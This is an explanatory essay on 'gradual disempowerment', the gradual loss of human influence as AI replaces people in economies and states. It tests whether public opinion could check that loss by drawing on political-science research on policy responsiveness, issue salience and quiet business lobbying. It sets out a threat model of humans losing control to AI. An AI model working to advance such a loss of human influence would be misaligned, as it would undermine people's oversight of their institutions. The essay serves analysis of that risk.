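# Can public opinion constrain a gradual loss of human influence to AI?

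## What is gradual AI disempowerment, and where does the public come in?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states through many small steps, each taken for its own local reason, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in work, administration and decision-making. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Writers on catastrophic AI risk had mostly imagined humans losing control quickly, through a sudden jump in what machines can do or a coordinated betrayal by many of them. Gradual disempowerment may leave people with little say in how the world runs even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

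*Position* (2025), by the same authors, presented a version of the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It is a position paper that reasons about incentives rather than reporting experiments, and nobody has observed the whole process. The worry has spread nonetheless. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson draws on economic history and the study of political institutions. He warns that higher productivity may come with a concentration of power that undermines those institutions unless people reinforce their local foundations. Gradual disempowerment reached general news in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), whose editors evidently assumed that most readers had not heard of it.

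### Why economies and states serve people

Economies and governments produce wars and pollution, but on balance they have benefited people. Populations have grown, incomes have risen and people live longer. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists this rough fit between institutions and human interests as the first premise of the argument that people could gradually lose influence to AI.

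Part of human influence is deliberate control. Shoppers stop buying a bad product, and the firm improves it or goes out of business. Voters vote out a government that has acted against their wishes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats voting as one loop in a control system, in which the electorate narrows the range of things a government can do and still stay in power. Rulers can also narrow what the people can do, for instance by restricting speech.

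The other part, which nobody planned, is that firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Both have therefore had reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably free, whatever their leaders felt about them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." On this view, Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. How well the historical record supports this is contested.

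AI could remove the need for human workers. Economists reply that there is always some wage at which hiring a person is profitable, and Duvenaud accepts the theory. But hiring has drawbacks besides the wage. Companies would not want to employ twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it, and adults may come to seem just as unappealing to employers compared with machines. A hospital that put a human surgeon in charge when a machine did the job more safely would seem reckless. Managers who would rather keep people on also face competitive pressure, since companies that resist automation lose ground to those that don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which is mostly about national security, describes much the same process, in which humans lose influence through a series of sensible-looking decisions that each save time or money, rather than through a coup.

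Once institutions no longer need people, people's deliberate control over them weakens too. Most people buy things with wages, so a person without a wage has less influence over what firms make. Voters can still remove a minister, but the new one would change little in a scenario 80,000 Hours imagines, where officials no longer understand the AI systems behind key services well enough to change what those systems do.

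The argument depends most on the claim that these losses reinforce each other. If voters try to protect jobs by law, companies that profit from replacing workers have a motive to lobby against the law and to pay for messages that make replacement look normal. As they grow, they have more money to do both. If they win, they get richer, which makes the next law easier to defeat. Meanwhile, a state funded by taxes on AI profits, and hardly at all by taxes on wages, has less reason to care whether the public feels represented. AI also gives it new ways to shape what the public thinks.

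Kulveit's later essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, criticizes a pattern in conversations about this. When people hear that automation will take away their economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute wealth. If they hear that the state may stop caring about them, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will hold it to account. If they hear that culture may drift as well, they look for an economic or political fix. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but each relies on a system that is becoming less dependent on people for the same reason as the others. This is a good answer to anyone who defends one institution by pointing to another. It doesn't show that they will all fail together, because it describes a mechanism whose strength hasn't been measured.

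### How people could be rich and powerless

Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay well off but have less and less influence, or absolute, where they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

Suppose AI multiplies total output a hundredfold while human incomes triple. Almost everyone lives better than before, but human spending as a share of the economy has fallen to three per cent of what it was, and firms cater to whoever is spending the most. This is relative disempowerment. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud expects something like it, perhaps for a long time. Prices fall, services improve, and people enjoy their luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. Absolute disempowerment comes later, if growth runs into some limit such as land or energy. A family with an acre of land and a fixed income then can't outbid machine businesses for the farmland and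 energy needed to produce its food. Duvenaud admits to having no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep collecting some small rent forever, and claims only that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

A state could go the same way. Elections would continue and public services would work well, but AI systems would draft the laws, advise ministers and run the agencies, and whichever party won could change very little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar end point, in which formal authority persists but effective influence disappears. In the absolute version, most people might live on a state payment in a country whose government doesn't need their work, taxes or military service. If the payment fell behind the price of food, they would have nothing they could withhold to make the government raise it.

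Relative disempowerment is the harder of the two for the public to notice, because daily life would show so little sign of it. A voter who judges governments by incomes, prices and waiting times would see all three improve and have good reason to vote for more of the same. Early adopters of AI would also succeed. 80,000 Hours sketches a scenario in which a financial firm beats its rivals with AI traders and politicians win elections with AI advisers, so competitors copy them. The problem appears only later, when a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's advice and the share price plummets. Duvenaud compares this to the British monarchy, which kept its formal position while the real decisions gradually moved to Parliament and the press.

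Some people might not mind losing influence to AI. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a society expertly managed by benevolent AI could look like a utopia. So public contentment doesn't prove that people have kept their influence or that someone has fooled them.

### Would people notice, and would it help?

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether humans would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", because the economy, culture and the state influence one another. People might use the state and culture to protect their economic position, but companies would be using their growing wealth to push both the other way. States might also gain so much influence over what people believe that citizens would find it harder to coordinate. In this account, gradual disempowerment also weakens the public opinion that might otherwise constrain it.

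Duvenaud adds that noticing a loss of influence may not be enough to prevent it. Many people can see a world war brewing, and their efforts to prevent it can make it worse. Everyone in a large company can watch it grow more bureaucratic without being able to stop it. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that trustworthy advice from AI is the biggest reason for hope, since it would help people see where events were heading. But advice helps less when people understand a problem and fail to act together, and a government might not let its citizens have AI that is good at organising against it.

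Critics think this account underestimates people's ability to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that their feedback loops only make matters worse. Tom Davidson, who works on how small groups could seize power with AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. He also thinks power is much more likely to concentrate among a few people than to leave human control altogether. This second disagreement matters less for ordinary voters, who lose out either way, and Davidson grants that states have less incentive to look after citizens whose labour has no value.

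The remaining dispute is whether large numbers of people would react and whether their reaction would be effective. If so, the argument for gradual disempowerment omits the main check on disempowerment; otherwise, the reassurance that people will deal with problems as they arise is worth very little.

### What would count as a constraint

Public opinion means a population's views on a public matter, usually as surveys record them. It constrains the gradual loss of human influence to AI if it stops, slows, reshapes or reverses that loss. A poll result alone does not count as a constraint, nor does a symbolic resolution or a law that companies can satisfy without changing anything they do.

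These take different amounts of public pressure. Nobody has measured the thresholds, but a rough order follows from what each has to overcome:

- Slowing is usually the cheapest. A few hundred determined residents may hold up a building permit, and a union may delay the introduction of a new system until the next contract, without a national majority behind them.
- Reshaping needs a legislature's attention for long enough to pass a law, for example one under which a named official must decide every refusal of a benefit. Firms may put up with such a rule, since they keep the market.
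- Stopping asks for a good deal more. The public has to hold a ban in place year after year while companies at home look for exemptions and competitors abroad go ahead.
- Reversing probably asks for most. By then agencies have let go the staff who knew how to do the work, firms have rebuilt themselves around machines, and the winners have money to defend what they won.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A public too weak to stop the process could therefore still matter a great deal if it slowed the process enough to preserve those means.

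Whichever of these it aims at, a public reaction that works through politics depends on six steps. People must notice a change, attribute it to a cause, care enough about it, find a political vehicle, get a law passed and see it enforced. A hypothetical case shows how each step can fail. A national benefits agency hands its decisions to an AI system. Claims that took six weeks now take a day, and most claimants notice the faster service.

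Some claimants lose money, though, and nobody at the agency can explain why. One blames the minister, another the recession, and a third her own paperwork. This harm is diffuse, meaning that it affects so many people and has so many causes that no single event, victim or culprit stands out. Many claimants will connect their loss with the AI system only after a politician, party, expert or other well-known figure does. Political scientists call a signal from such a source an elite cue, and people use these cues to decide what they think.

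Suppose people do make the connection, and seven in ten tell a pollster that a human should decide such cases. They may still vote on rents. Their opinion is clear, but the issue has low salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they judge politicians, as distinct from which side they take. Even if the issue does matter to them, they still need a party, union, campaign or ballot measure through which to press the demand. Where the main parties agree about AI, a voter has no obvious way to vote against the parties' shared position.

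The public then needs leverage to get a law out of a reluctant legislature. Leverage is whatever citizens can withhold or impose to make a government or company give way, such as votes, taxes, labour, compliance or protest. The agency's clerks might once have gone on strike, but the agency no longer employs them. Even if the law passes and requires a human to review every refusal, an official can comply by approving four hundred of the machine's recommendations a day without deciding any of the cases.

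If each of the six links held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about half the time. At 80%, it would hold about a quarter of the time. Real links depend on each other, which can help. One bad scandal may get the public through the first four links in a week, and nervous politicians sometimes act before most voters have noticed anything. Kulveit and colleagues expect the dependence to hurt instead, because the same loss of economic importance that gives people something to protest about also weakens the later links, where they would need leverage most.

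## How often does government policy follow public opinion?

Political scientists have spent decades testing how much of this chain holds in ordinary politics. Most of their work covers issues such as taxes, health care, abortion and defence in the United States, with a smaller body of work on Europe. Hardly any of it concerns AI, but it is still the best available base rate for whether people who want protection from AI will get it. Most counts find that policy agrees with the public between half and two-thirds of the time. The figures vary partly because researchers define agreement differently.

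### Responsiveness and congruence

Responsiveness means that policy moves in the direction in which public preferences differ or change. Congruence means that policy matches what the majority or the typical citizen wants. A government can be good at one and bad at the other. Wlezien (2026), in *On Policy Responsiveness*, separates the two with an equation that political scientists have used since the 1970s:

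P = a + B·P* + error

P is the policy in force and P* is the policy that the public prefers, both on the same scale. B is how far policy shifts when the public's preference shifts by one unit. The constant a is any tilt in policy unrelated to differences in opinion. The error term covers everything else that affects policy, such as courts, budgets and lobbying.

Suppose three states each decide what share of benefit refusals a human official must make, rather than an AI system. The public in the first state wants 20%, in the second 50% and in the third 80%. With no error, different values of a and B give these policies:

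| a | B | Public wants 20% | Public wants 50% | Public wants 80% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% | Perfect congruence |
| −15 | 1 | 5% | 35% | 65% | Fully responsive, always 15 points short |
| 25 | 0.5 | 35% | 50% | 65% | Half as responsive as it could be |
| −25 | 1.5 | 5% | 50% | 95% | Policy exaggerates differences in opinion |
| 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | No responsiveness |

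In the second row, a public that wants more human decisions gets more of them, so a researcher who looked only at B would find no problem, even though all three publics get less than they want. In the last row, the government ignores opinion, but a state whose people happened to want exactly 40% would still have perfect congruence. A negative B, which is not in the table, would mean that policy moves against opinion.

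P* is very hard to measure because pollsters usually ask whether people favour a proposal, and seldom how much of something they want. Someone who supports raising the minimum wage to $12 may prefer $15, or $11. Most studies therefore use majority congruence, which measures only whether the government did what most respondents said they favoured.

Counting this way can make a government look more responsive than it is. Supporters of President George W. Bush's tax cuts outnumbered opponents, often by two to one or more, so the cuts count as following majority opinion. But the political scientist Larry Bartels points to plenty of survey evidence that most Americans would have preferred smaller cuts, spread more evenly. Similarly, if a poll showed a large majority for "regulating AI", almost any bill to regulate it would count as following public opinion, including one that changed very little.

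### What the counts show

In the classic American study, *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared shifts in public opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half expected by chance. The match was closest for large, stable shifts on issues people cared about. Page and Shapiro found that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but warned against concluding that government responds to the public throughout American politics.

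Twenty years later Paul Burstein reviewed the published research and found that opinion had some effect in roughly three-quarters of the tests. The effect mostly remained when researchers accounted for interest groups and parties. This is fairly encouraging, although "some effect" is a weak standard that a government with a B of 0.2 would meet.

The record looks worse on congruence, which is how often policy matches the majority's view. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) estimated opinion on 39 policies in each of the 50 American states. Policy responded strongly to opinion but matched the majority's view only about half the time. In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka found 59% congruence on ten prominent issues across the same states, compared with the 50% that random policymaking would have produced. Congruence was 18 or 19 points higher in states that allow citizens to vote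 directly on laws. Results for Europe were more positive. Anne Rasmussen, Stefanie Reher and Dimiter Toshkov (2019) found a strong link between opinion and policy and substantial congruence across 31 democracies, with little sign that the electoral system made a difference.

Policy can respond strongly to public opinion and still match the majority's view no more than half the time. This can happen when a law needs much more than majority support to pass. Suppose states adopt a law only once 65% of their people support it. States with more support are more likely to have the law, so policy is responsive, but a majority of between 50% and 65% doesn't get the law it wants.

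*Collective Representation in Congress* (Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, 2025) compared public opinion with what the US Congress did on 103 important issues from 2006 to 2022, using a survey of tens of thousands of Americans a year about bills then before Congress. Congress did what the majority wanted on 55% of the issues. When it didn't, it had usually failed to pass a popular bill, such as gun control. It seldom passed unpopular bills, though it did so on foreign relations and during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. The House was more likely to pass a bill the more people supported it. In the Senate, public support made no difference to a bill's chances, but a split between the parties greatly reduced them. Nearly half of the issues never got a vote in a chamber that had to approve them.

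This asymmetry helps a hostile public when AI companies need a new law, for instance one that overrides stricter state rules, because the obstacles in Congress make the law hard to pass. But a firm or an agency usually needs no new law to replace a clerk with software. To prevent that, the public has to get a bill passed, and the same obstacles stand in its way.

### Which issues get polled

Most studies comparing public opinion with policy use whatever questions pollsters happened to ask. In *Democracy's Denominator*, Barabas (2016) instead started with issues on the national legislative agenda and then looked for matching polls. He found that opinion was mostly unrelated to policy outcomes, and that the relation was negative on salient issues. He also reviewed published studies and found that their results depended on whether they started from polls or from the agenda.

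The starting point matters because polls cover only some of the issues a legislature deals with. Suppose a legislature deals with 100 issues. Pollsters asked about 30 of them, and policy followed the majority on 20. A study that starts from the polls would find that policy followed opinion two-thirds of the time. The true rate across all 100 issues is 48% if the legislature did what most people would have wanted on 28 of the other 70, and 76% if it did so on 56 of them. Pollsters also ask about ideas that no legislature was going to take up. When most people oppose such an idea, a study that starts from polls may count the inaction as government following opinion.

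Including the missing issues could raise or lower the estimate. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki think it would raise their own figure. Pollsters don't ask Americans about the repeal of Prohibition or standard nutrition labels, because nearly everyone is content with those laws and Congress leaves them alone. They also recognise a worrying category of contested issues that get little attention, where narrow interests may beat the public, but nobody knows how large this category is.

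Polls would probably miss many steps in a gradual loss of human influence to AI. A national poll might well include a question about superintelligence, but is unlikely to include one about a benefits agency's contract for software that ranks claims. Barabas argues more broadly that responsiveness could decline without researchers noticing, because surveys often leave out the concrete choices that governments face.

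### Whose opinion counts

The average agreement between policy and public opinion can also hide who has influence. Suppose the richest tenth of citizens agree with everyone else on eight issues out of ten, and the government always does what the richest tenth want. Most people then get their way 80% of the time while having no influence. Some political scientists call this coincidental representation.

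Coincidental representation lasts only while interests coincide, just as good treatment from institutions that need people lasts only while they need them. People who own AI systems may come to want different things from people who lose wages to those systems. A long record of policy matching public opinion before that split would be weak evidence of what happens afterward.

In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested for unequal influence using data Gilens had collected on 1,779 proposed changes to US federal policy between 1981 and 2002, each with a national poll question. For every proposal, Gilens estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, worked out where 43 prominent interest groups stood, and checked whether the change happened within four years. When Gilens and Page put the typical citizen, the affluent and the interest groups into one statistical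 model, the affluent and business groups had substantial independent influence, while the typical citizen had little or none. A change had about an 18% chance of happening if one in five affluent people favoured it, and about a 45% chance if four in five did.

News outlets took this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy. Omar Bashir replied in 2015 that the model explained very little of the variation in outcomes and that, in simulations, it tended to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) counted how often each group got its way. Affluent and middle-income Americans took opposite sides on 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent won 53% of the time and the middle 47%. This count treats a two-point disagreement the same as a thirty-point one, but a near-even split is hard to reconcile with the idea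 that the middle never gets its way.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, challenges the statistics behind Gilens's earlier work, which reached the same conclusion. People at different incomes have very similar preferences. Support at the 50th income percentile correlates with support at the 90th at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. To tell the groups apart, Gilens kept only the proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. This selection can create Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears in the combined data.

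Four invented policies show how it works:

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| X | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| Y | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Z | 70% | 50% | 35% |

The affluent like W and X more than the poor do, and the reverse is true of Y and Z. Within each pair, the policy with more support among the poor has a better chance of adoption. But when all four are combined, the average chance of adoption is 35% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support a policy, so the poor appear to have no influence.

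On the 723 proposals where the poor and the affluent disagreed by more than ten points, Gilens's method estimated the influence of the poor at 0.02, which is effectively zero, and that of the affluent at 0.46. Enns then adjusted for the fact that proposals the affluent liked more were likelier to pass at any given level of support, and the estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He also generated artificial data in which both groups had equal influence, and Gilens's method still produced an estimate near zero for the poor.

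The invented policies' chances of adoption fit a government that listens only to the affluent equally as well as one that responds to the poor but gives a 20-point head start to whatever the affluent like more than the poor do. Enns built a head start into his artificial data too, and that might itself be a form of affluent influence. He considers this and thinks the evidence is inconclusive. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, against 6% of the poor. A head start for that cut is hard to see as an advantage for the affluent, since 83% of them didn't support it.

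Enns concludes that Gilens's data cannot show whether government ignores poor or middle-income people or listens to them. He thinks the data can support a comparison between the public as a whole and organised groups. In that comparison, both public opinion and the positions of business groups predict policy, with no statistically significant difference between the two. Some of the public's apparent influence could still be coincidental representation, since the views of the public as a whole correlate with those of the affluent at 0.95.

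The data also don't cover the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers might earn together. Enns thinks that billionaires and the largest corporations may well have undue influence, and they matter most for AI.

### The public as a thermostat

So far opinion has appeared as something fixed that policy either follows or doesn't. Wlezien developed a model in the 1990s in which the public works like a thermostat, asking for less of a policy once government supplies more of it, and for more once it supplies less:

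R = P* − P

R is the relative preference, or how much more or less the public wants than it has now. In the earlier example of the share of benefit refusals that a human must decide, suppose the public wants 60% (P*) while the law requires 40%. R is +20, and most people tell pollsters that the government should do more. If the government raises the requirement to 55%, R falls to +5 and the demand fades. If a later government raises it to 70%, R becomes −10 and people start complaining about red tape, even though P* has stayed at 60% throughout.

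Many standard survey questions measure something like R, since they ask whether the government is doing too much, too little or about the right amount. A drop in support for "more regulation" after a law passes may therefore mean only that people got some of what they wanted, not that they changed their minds or that an industry persuaded them.

The thermostat works only if people have a rough idea of where policy stands. Wlezien finds that they often do, at least on issues they care about, though their knowledge is thin and general. In many policy areas, only a small part of the population knows what is going on. It is also hard to tell from polls when the public wants neither more nor less of a policy, because the answers depend on how the question is worded. Large majorities of Americans want to spend less on "welfare" and more on "the poor", and people ask for more of almost everything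 when the question leaves out the cost.

Gradual change makes this requirement harder to meet, because the public responds to the policy it thinks it has. Suppose the law still requires humans to decide 40% of refusals, but officials have begun to rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations, and the real share is 10%. R should have risen from 20 to 50, but people who go by the law will still perceive a gap of 20. Or suppose a legislature passes a law with an impressive name that raises the real share only from 40% to 42%, and people believe it reached 60%. Their demand for action would disappear.

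Federal systems add another source of confusion, because people may ask less of one level of government when another has acted. Strong AI laws in a few American states could reduce the pressure for a national law, even among people whom the state laws don't protect. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but the model gives a reason to look for it.

### The current argument about representation

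Wlezien's essay, subtitled *Conditions for Effective Demand and Supply*, appeared in the *Journal of Public Policy* in 2026 with several replies. On the demand side, people need preferences, some knowledge of what the government is doing, and a willingness to let both affect their votes. On the supply side, politicians need to know what people want, have a reason to act on it, and be able to do so.

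Each condition holds some of the time. Politicians often misjudge how many people support a policy. Voters also weigh the economy, the candidates and their own party loyalties, so a single vote reveals very little about their views on any one issue. Laws are often general, which leaves officials to settle the details after a law passes, when few people are watching. Researchers have found a gap even between the money legislatures approve and the money governments then spend.

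Ryan (2026), in *A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy*, summarizes Wlezien's essay as finding a surprising amount of congruence between public opinion and policy. Wlezien himself is more guarded. He thinks responsiveness is real but not the norm, that it appears mainly on highly salient issues and in the general direction of policy, and that it may have declined. He is optimistic relative to scholars who think elections hardly make governments responsive at all.

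Scudder and Grillos ask in their reply how much responsiveness we should expect. They argue that zero is the wrong benchmark, because politicians and voters would agree on some things anyway, and that perfect agreement is also wrong, because a majority may want to strip a minority of its rights. They recommend comparing countries, periods and issues, and checking each link between the public and policy separately instead of relying on one overall score. This seems right to me for AI in particular, because an overall score would come too late to be useful.

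Scudder and Grillos also cite experimental evidence that Americans respond as well to politicians who listen to them as to politicians who give them the policy they asked for. They regard fair listening as part of a healthy democracy, but it also gives governments a way to relieve public pressure without changing policy. People who feel heard at public hearings on AI may push less hard for legislation. Wlezien accepts that this could happen, though he reads the research as showing that voters often want more than a hearing.

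Researchers also disagree about why politicians follow public opinion. Matsusaka (2025) suggests that voters get their way mostly by electing people who already agree with them, whereas the usual explanation is that politicians fear losing the next election. The study compared 4,192 votes by state legislators, on 33 laws in ten states, with referendum results showing what each legislator's district wanted. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time. Their own ideology explained their votes much better than local opinion did, and they were not reliably more faithful to their districts when elections were competitive or the media paid more attention.

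If voters affect policy mainly by choosing legislators who already agree with them, public opinion has less influence on new issues. Voters who chose a legislator for her views on taxes and abortion have learned little about how she will vote on AI, and the threat of losing her seat may not change that vote.

### Who is following whom?

All of these studies have trouble showing that public opinion caused the policy. The two may match because the government followed the public, because leaders persuaded the public to support what they already planned to do, or because something else influenced both. Researchers can't settle this with an experiment, since they can't change a whole country's opinion and then observe what its government does.

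Researchers look at timing instead. Wlezien reports that policy tends to change after preferences do, with little evidence of the reverse order. If people simply came to like whatever their leaders did, getting more of a policy should make them want still more of it, but on many issues they want less, as the thermostat model predicts. This is good evidence against the crudest version of the worry, in which the public just approves whatever policy it gets.

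It doesn't address a subtler version, raised by critics in the same forum, in which a powerful group shapes what people want and lobbies the government at the same time. For example, AI companies might advertise the benefits of automated public services in the spring, support for automation might rise in the summer, and the legislature might loosen the rules in the autumn. Because opinion changed before policy, a study based on timing would count this as a government responding to its people.

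## How much does issue salience change the answer?

A poll counts everyone's answer equally, however little they have thought about the issue. Politicians who want to keep their seats need to know how many people will change their vote over it, and the side with far fewer supporters can have more of these voters.

### Why a large majority can lose

Each voter has a single vote with which to judge a candidate on everything. One simple way to model the choice gives every issue a weight, w, and makes each voter's weights add up to one. If s is how much better or worse a candidate is than the rival on each issue, the voter's overall verdict is:

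w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Suppose a voter gives the cost of living a weight of 0.50, health care 0.45, and whether a human must decide benefit refusals 0.05. The voter scores Candidate A against the rival on a scale from −1 to 1, and rates A slightly worse on the cost of living (−0.2), level on health care (0) and far better on benefit refusals (+1). The weighted scores add up to −0.10 + 0 + 0.05, or −0.05, so the voter chooses the rival despite preferring A's position on benefit refusals.

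The weights have a fixed sum, so one issue can gain weight only if another loses it. A recession can lower the weight on AI without changing anyone's mind about AI. Even if AI causes the job losses, voters may put the extra weight on jobs and reward whichever party has the most convincing plan for jobs, which might involve more AI.

In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000 people, 700 want a law requiring human decisions, 100 oppose it and 200 have no opinion. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the law, a politician who backs it gains seven votes and loses ten.

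| Situation | Votes gained by backing the law | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 | 10 |
| All 200 undecided people become supporters, and 1% of them vote on the issue | 9 | 10 |
| Support stays at 700, but 2% of supporters vote on the issue | 14 | 10 |

Even if every undecided person came to support the law, bringing support to 90%, it would still lose a politician more votes than it gained. If another seven existing supporters cared enough to switch their vote, it would gain clearly more than it lost. These numbers exclude people who feel strongly but would never vote for the other party, since a politician has little to fear from them in a general election. A difference of three votes also matters only in a close race.

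Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019), in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, tested this logic on the US Senate. Senators serve six-year terms and a third of them face election every two years, so some senators voting on any given bill are close to an election and others are years away from one. The voters who care most about guns oppose controls. Democratic senators mostly favour controls, but once they were within two years of facing voters, their likelihood of siding with the gun lobby rose by 7 to 8.5 percentage points. Tom Harkin of Iowa, for example, voted pro-gun only once on the bills in the study, in 2008, when he was up for re-election.

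On the environment, the committed minority wants more regulation, and Republican senators moved about two points towards it as elections approached. On abortion, where there are committed voters on both sides, senators didn't move. Senators who were retiring or held safe seats didn't move on guns or the environment either, which is hard to explain unless the others moved because they feared losing. Campaign money looks like a poor alternative explanation, since lobbying spending on gun regulation was about 2% of that on finance or health.

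Which party holds the seat matters much more than how soon the next election is. Republicans were about 42 points more likely than Democrats to vote pro-gun, and an approaching election closed roughly a fifth of that gap. On the environment, it closed about a twentieth of the gap between the parties. Still, the environmental result is mildly encouraging for people who want to limit the spread of AI, because it shows that a committed minority can push for regulation as well as against it.

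### What the measures of salience miss

Researchers can't directly observe how much weight a voter gives each issue, so they use substitutes. The oldest is a survey question asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Pollsters have asked it for decades, so it is useful for tracking an issue over time. But it leaves out people's second and third concerns, and anything they care deeply about but think is going well. It also doesn't measure which side people are on or whether the issue would affect their vote. In Gallup surveys from 2017, fewer than 2% of Americans named gun control and fewer than 0.5% named abortion. Someone who lost a job to software would probably answer "unemployment", and the survey would record no concern about AI.

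Media coverage is easier to collect for many issues. Toshkov, Mäder and Rasmussen (2018), in *Party Government and Policy Responsiveness*, counted articles in one national newspaper per country, from a month before each opinion poll to a month after it. This count measures what editors think is worth printing, but readers may skip the articles, and small groups may care intensely about issues the paper ignores. Newspapers also cover some issues because a legislature is about to act on them, in which case the coverage is partly a result of the policy change it seems to explain. Counting only articles published around the time of the poll reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

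Asking people why they voted as they did comes closest to measuring how much each issue mattered to them. But many people choose a party first and then give that party's favourite issue as their reason. Exit polls also usually offer a short list of issues, so they miss any concern that isn't on it.

These measures can give different results for the same issue. After a mass shooting, gun control may dominate the news while hardly anyone calls it the country's most important problem, and only a few people, mostly on one side of the debate, base their vote on it.

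### Does salience make governments listen?

American studies have reached different conclusions about whether policy follows public opinion more closely on salient issues. Page and Shapiro's results suggest that it does, but Barabas's suggest that it doesn't. Lax and Phillips found that salience was among the largest influences on how well state policies matched majority opinion.

Toshkov and colleagues followed 306 specific proposals from polls in Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom for up to four years each to see whether the government adopted them. Raising public support from 50% to 60% increased the likelihood of adoption by only about two percentage points. Proposals with more newspaper coverage were more likely to become policy. But the researchers found no evidence that public support counted for more on heavily covered proposals, as it should have if coverage made governments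 listen to the public. The estimate of this extra effect was 0.18 with a standard error of 0.42, so a fairly large effect in either direction is still possible. The polls also probably left out the most obscure proposals, where a lack of attention might matter most.

The findings conflict partly because public attention makes a government more likely to act and may also make it more likely to do what most people want. The European study supports the first effect but is inconclusive on the second. A politician under pressure to "do something about AI" could respond with a law that most voters wouldn't have chosen.

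### Quiet politics

The worked example assumes that both sides are voters. Large companies have few votes of their own but many other ways to influence a law, and these work best when hardly anyone is paying attention.

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist, called this quiet politics in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In all four, managers of large firms got the rules they wanted, often against strong political opposition. Managers understand the technical details better than legislators or reporters do, and often sit on the committees that write the rules, according to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book. Politicians have little reason to challenge them. Culpepper argues in a later chapter, *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay* (2012), that a party would have to build expertise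 and pick a fight with managers over something for which voters would give it almost no credit.

The Dutch case shows how this can work over many years. In the 1990s most large Dutch companies had defences against hostile takeovers. For example, a company could issue special shares to a friendly business when a bidder appeared, or limit how many votes any one shareholder could cast. Investors and the Liberal Party (VVD), which was in government from 1994 to 2006, wanted to weaken these defences.

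One response was a committee on corporate governance under Jaap Peters, a former chairman of the insurance company Aegon. Listed companies, pension funds and the stock exchange had representatives on it, but trade unions did not. In 1997 it made 40 voluntary recommendations. Most companies had ignored most of them by January 2000, according to IR Impact's *A prayer without an end* (2000). Scholars of corporate finance treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that it worked well for the managers, whose first priority was to keep their takeover defences.

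In late 1997 the government also proposed a bill, described in Eurofound's *Corporate governance* (1998), that would have let a court in Amsterdam order a company to lift its defences if a bidder had held 70% of the shares for at least a year. The reform was modest, since someone who owned most of a company would still have had to wait a year and then go to court. Two years later the bill had stalled because it clashed with a planned European directive, some politicians thought a year was too long, and parliament had asked for advice from a council on which employers and unions were bound to disagree. The justice minister, Donner, finally withdrew it in a one-sentence letter, *Brief van de Minister van Justitie houdende intrekking van het wetsvoorstel* (2006). Culpepper (2010), in *The Netherlands and the Myth of the Corporatist Coalition*, credits a well-organised managers' lobby with defeating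 the reformers.

However, Eurofound reports that unions were also fairly supportive of the defences and that works councils usually sided with their own managers against a bidder. The lobby also benefited from delays that Dutch managers did not have to arrange, because the European directive caused them. The losers were investors and a governing party rather than a mass public, so the case is better evidence that managers can outlast a government on a technical question than that they can defeat a majority of citizens.

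A lot of AI policy is like this. For instance, firms that sell automated decision systems are likely to help decide what counts as human review of those systems' decisions, and few voters will hear about the discussions.

Culpepper thinks business loses much of this advantage once the public cares. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, conflicts of interest at accounting firms became a public issue, which made it worthwhile for reporters to learn the details and for politicians to take on the industry. But public attention doesn't always produce the result people want. *Public Opinion and Executive Compensation* examines American firms between 1992 and 2008 and finds that after more negative press about chief executives' pay, firms granted fewer stock options, the most criticised form of pay. They raised salaries and other less controversial pay instead, and total pay stayed the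 same.

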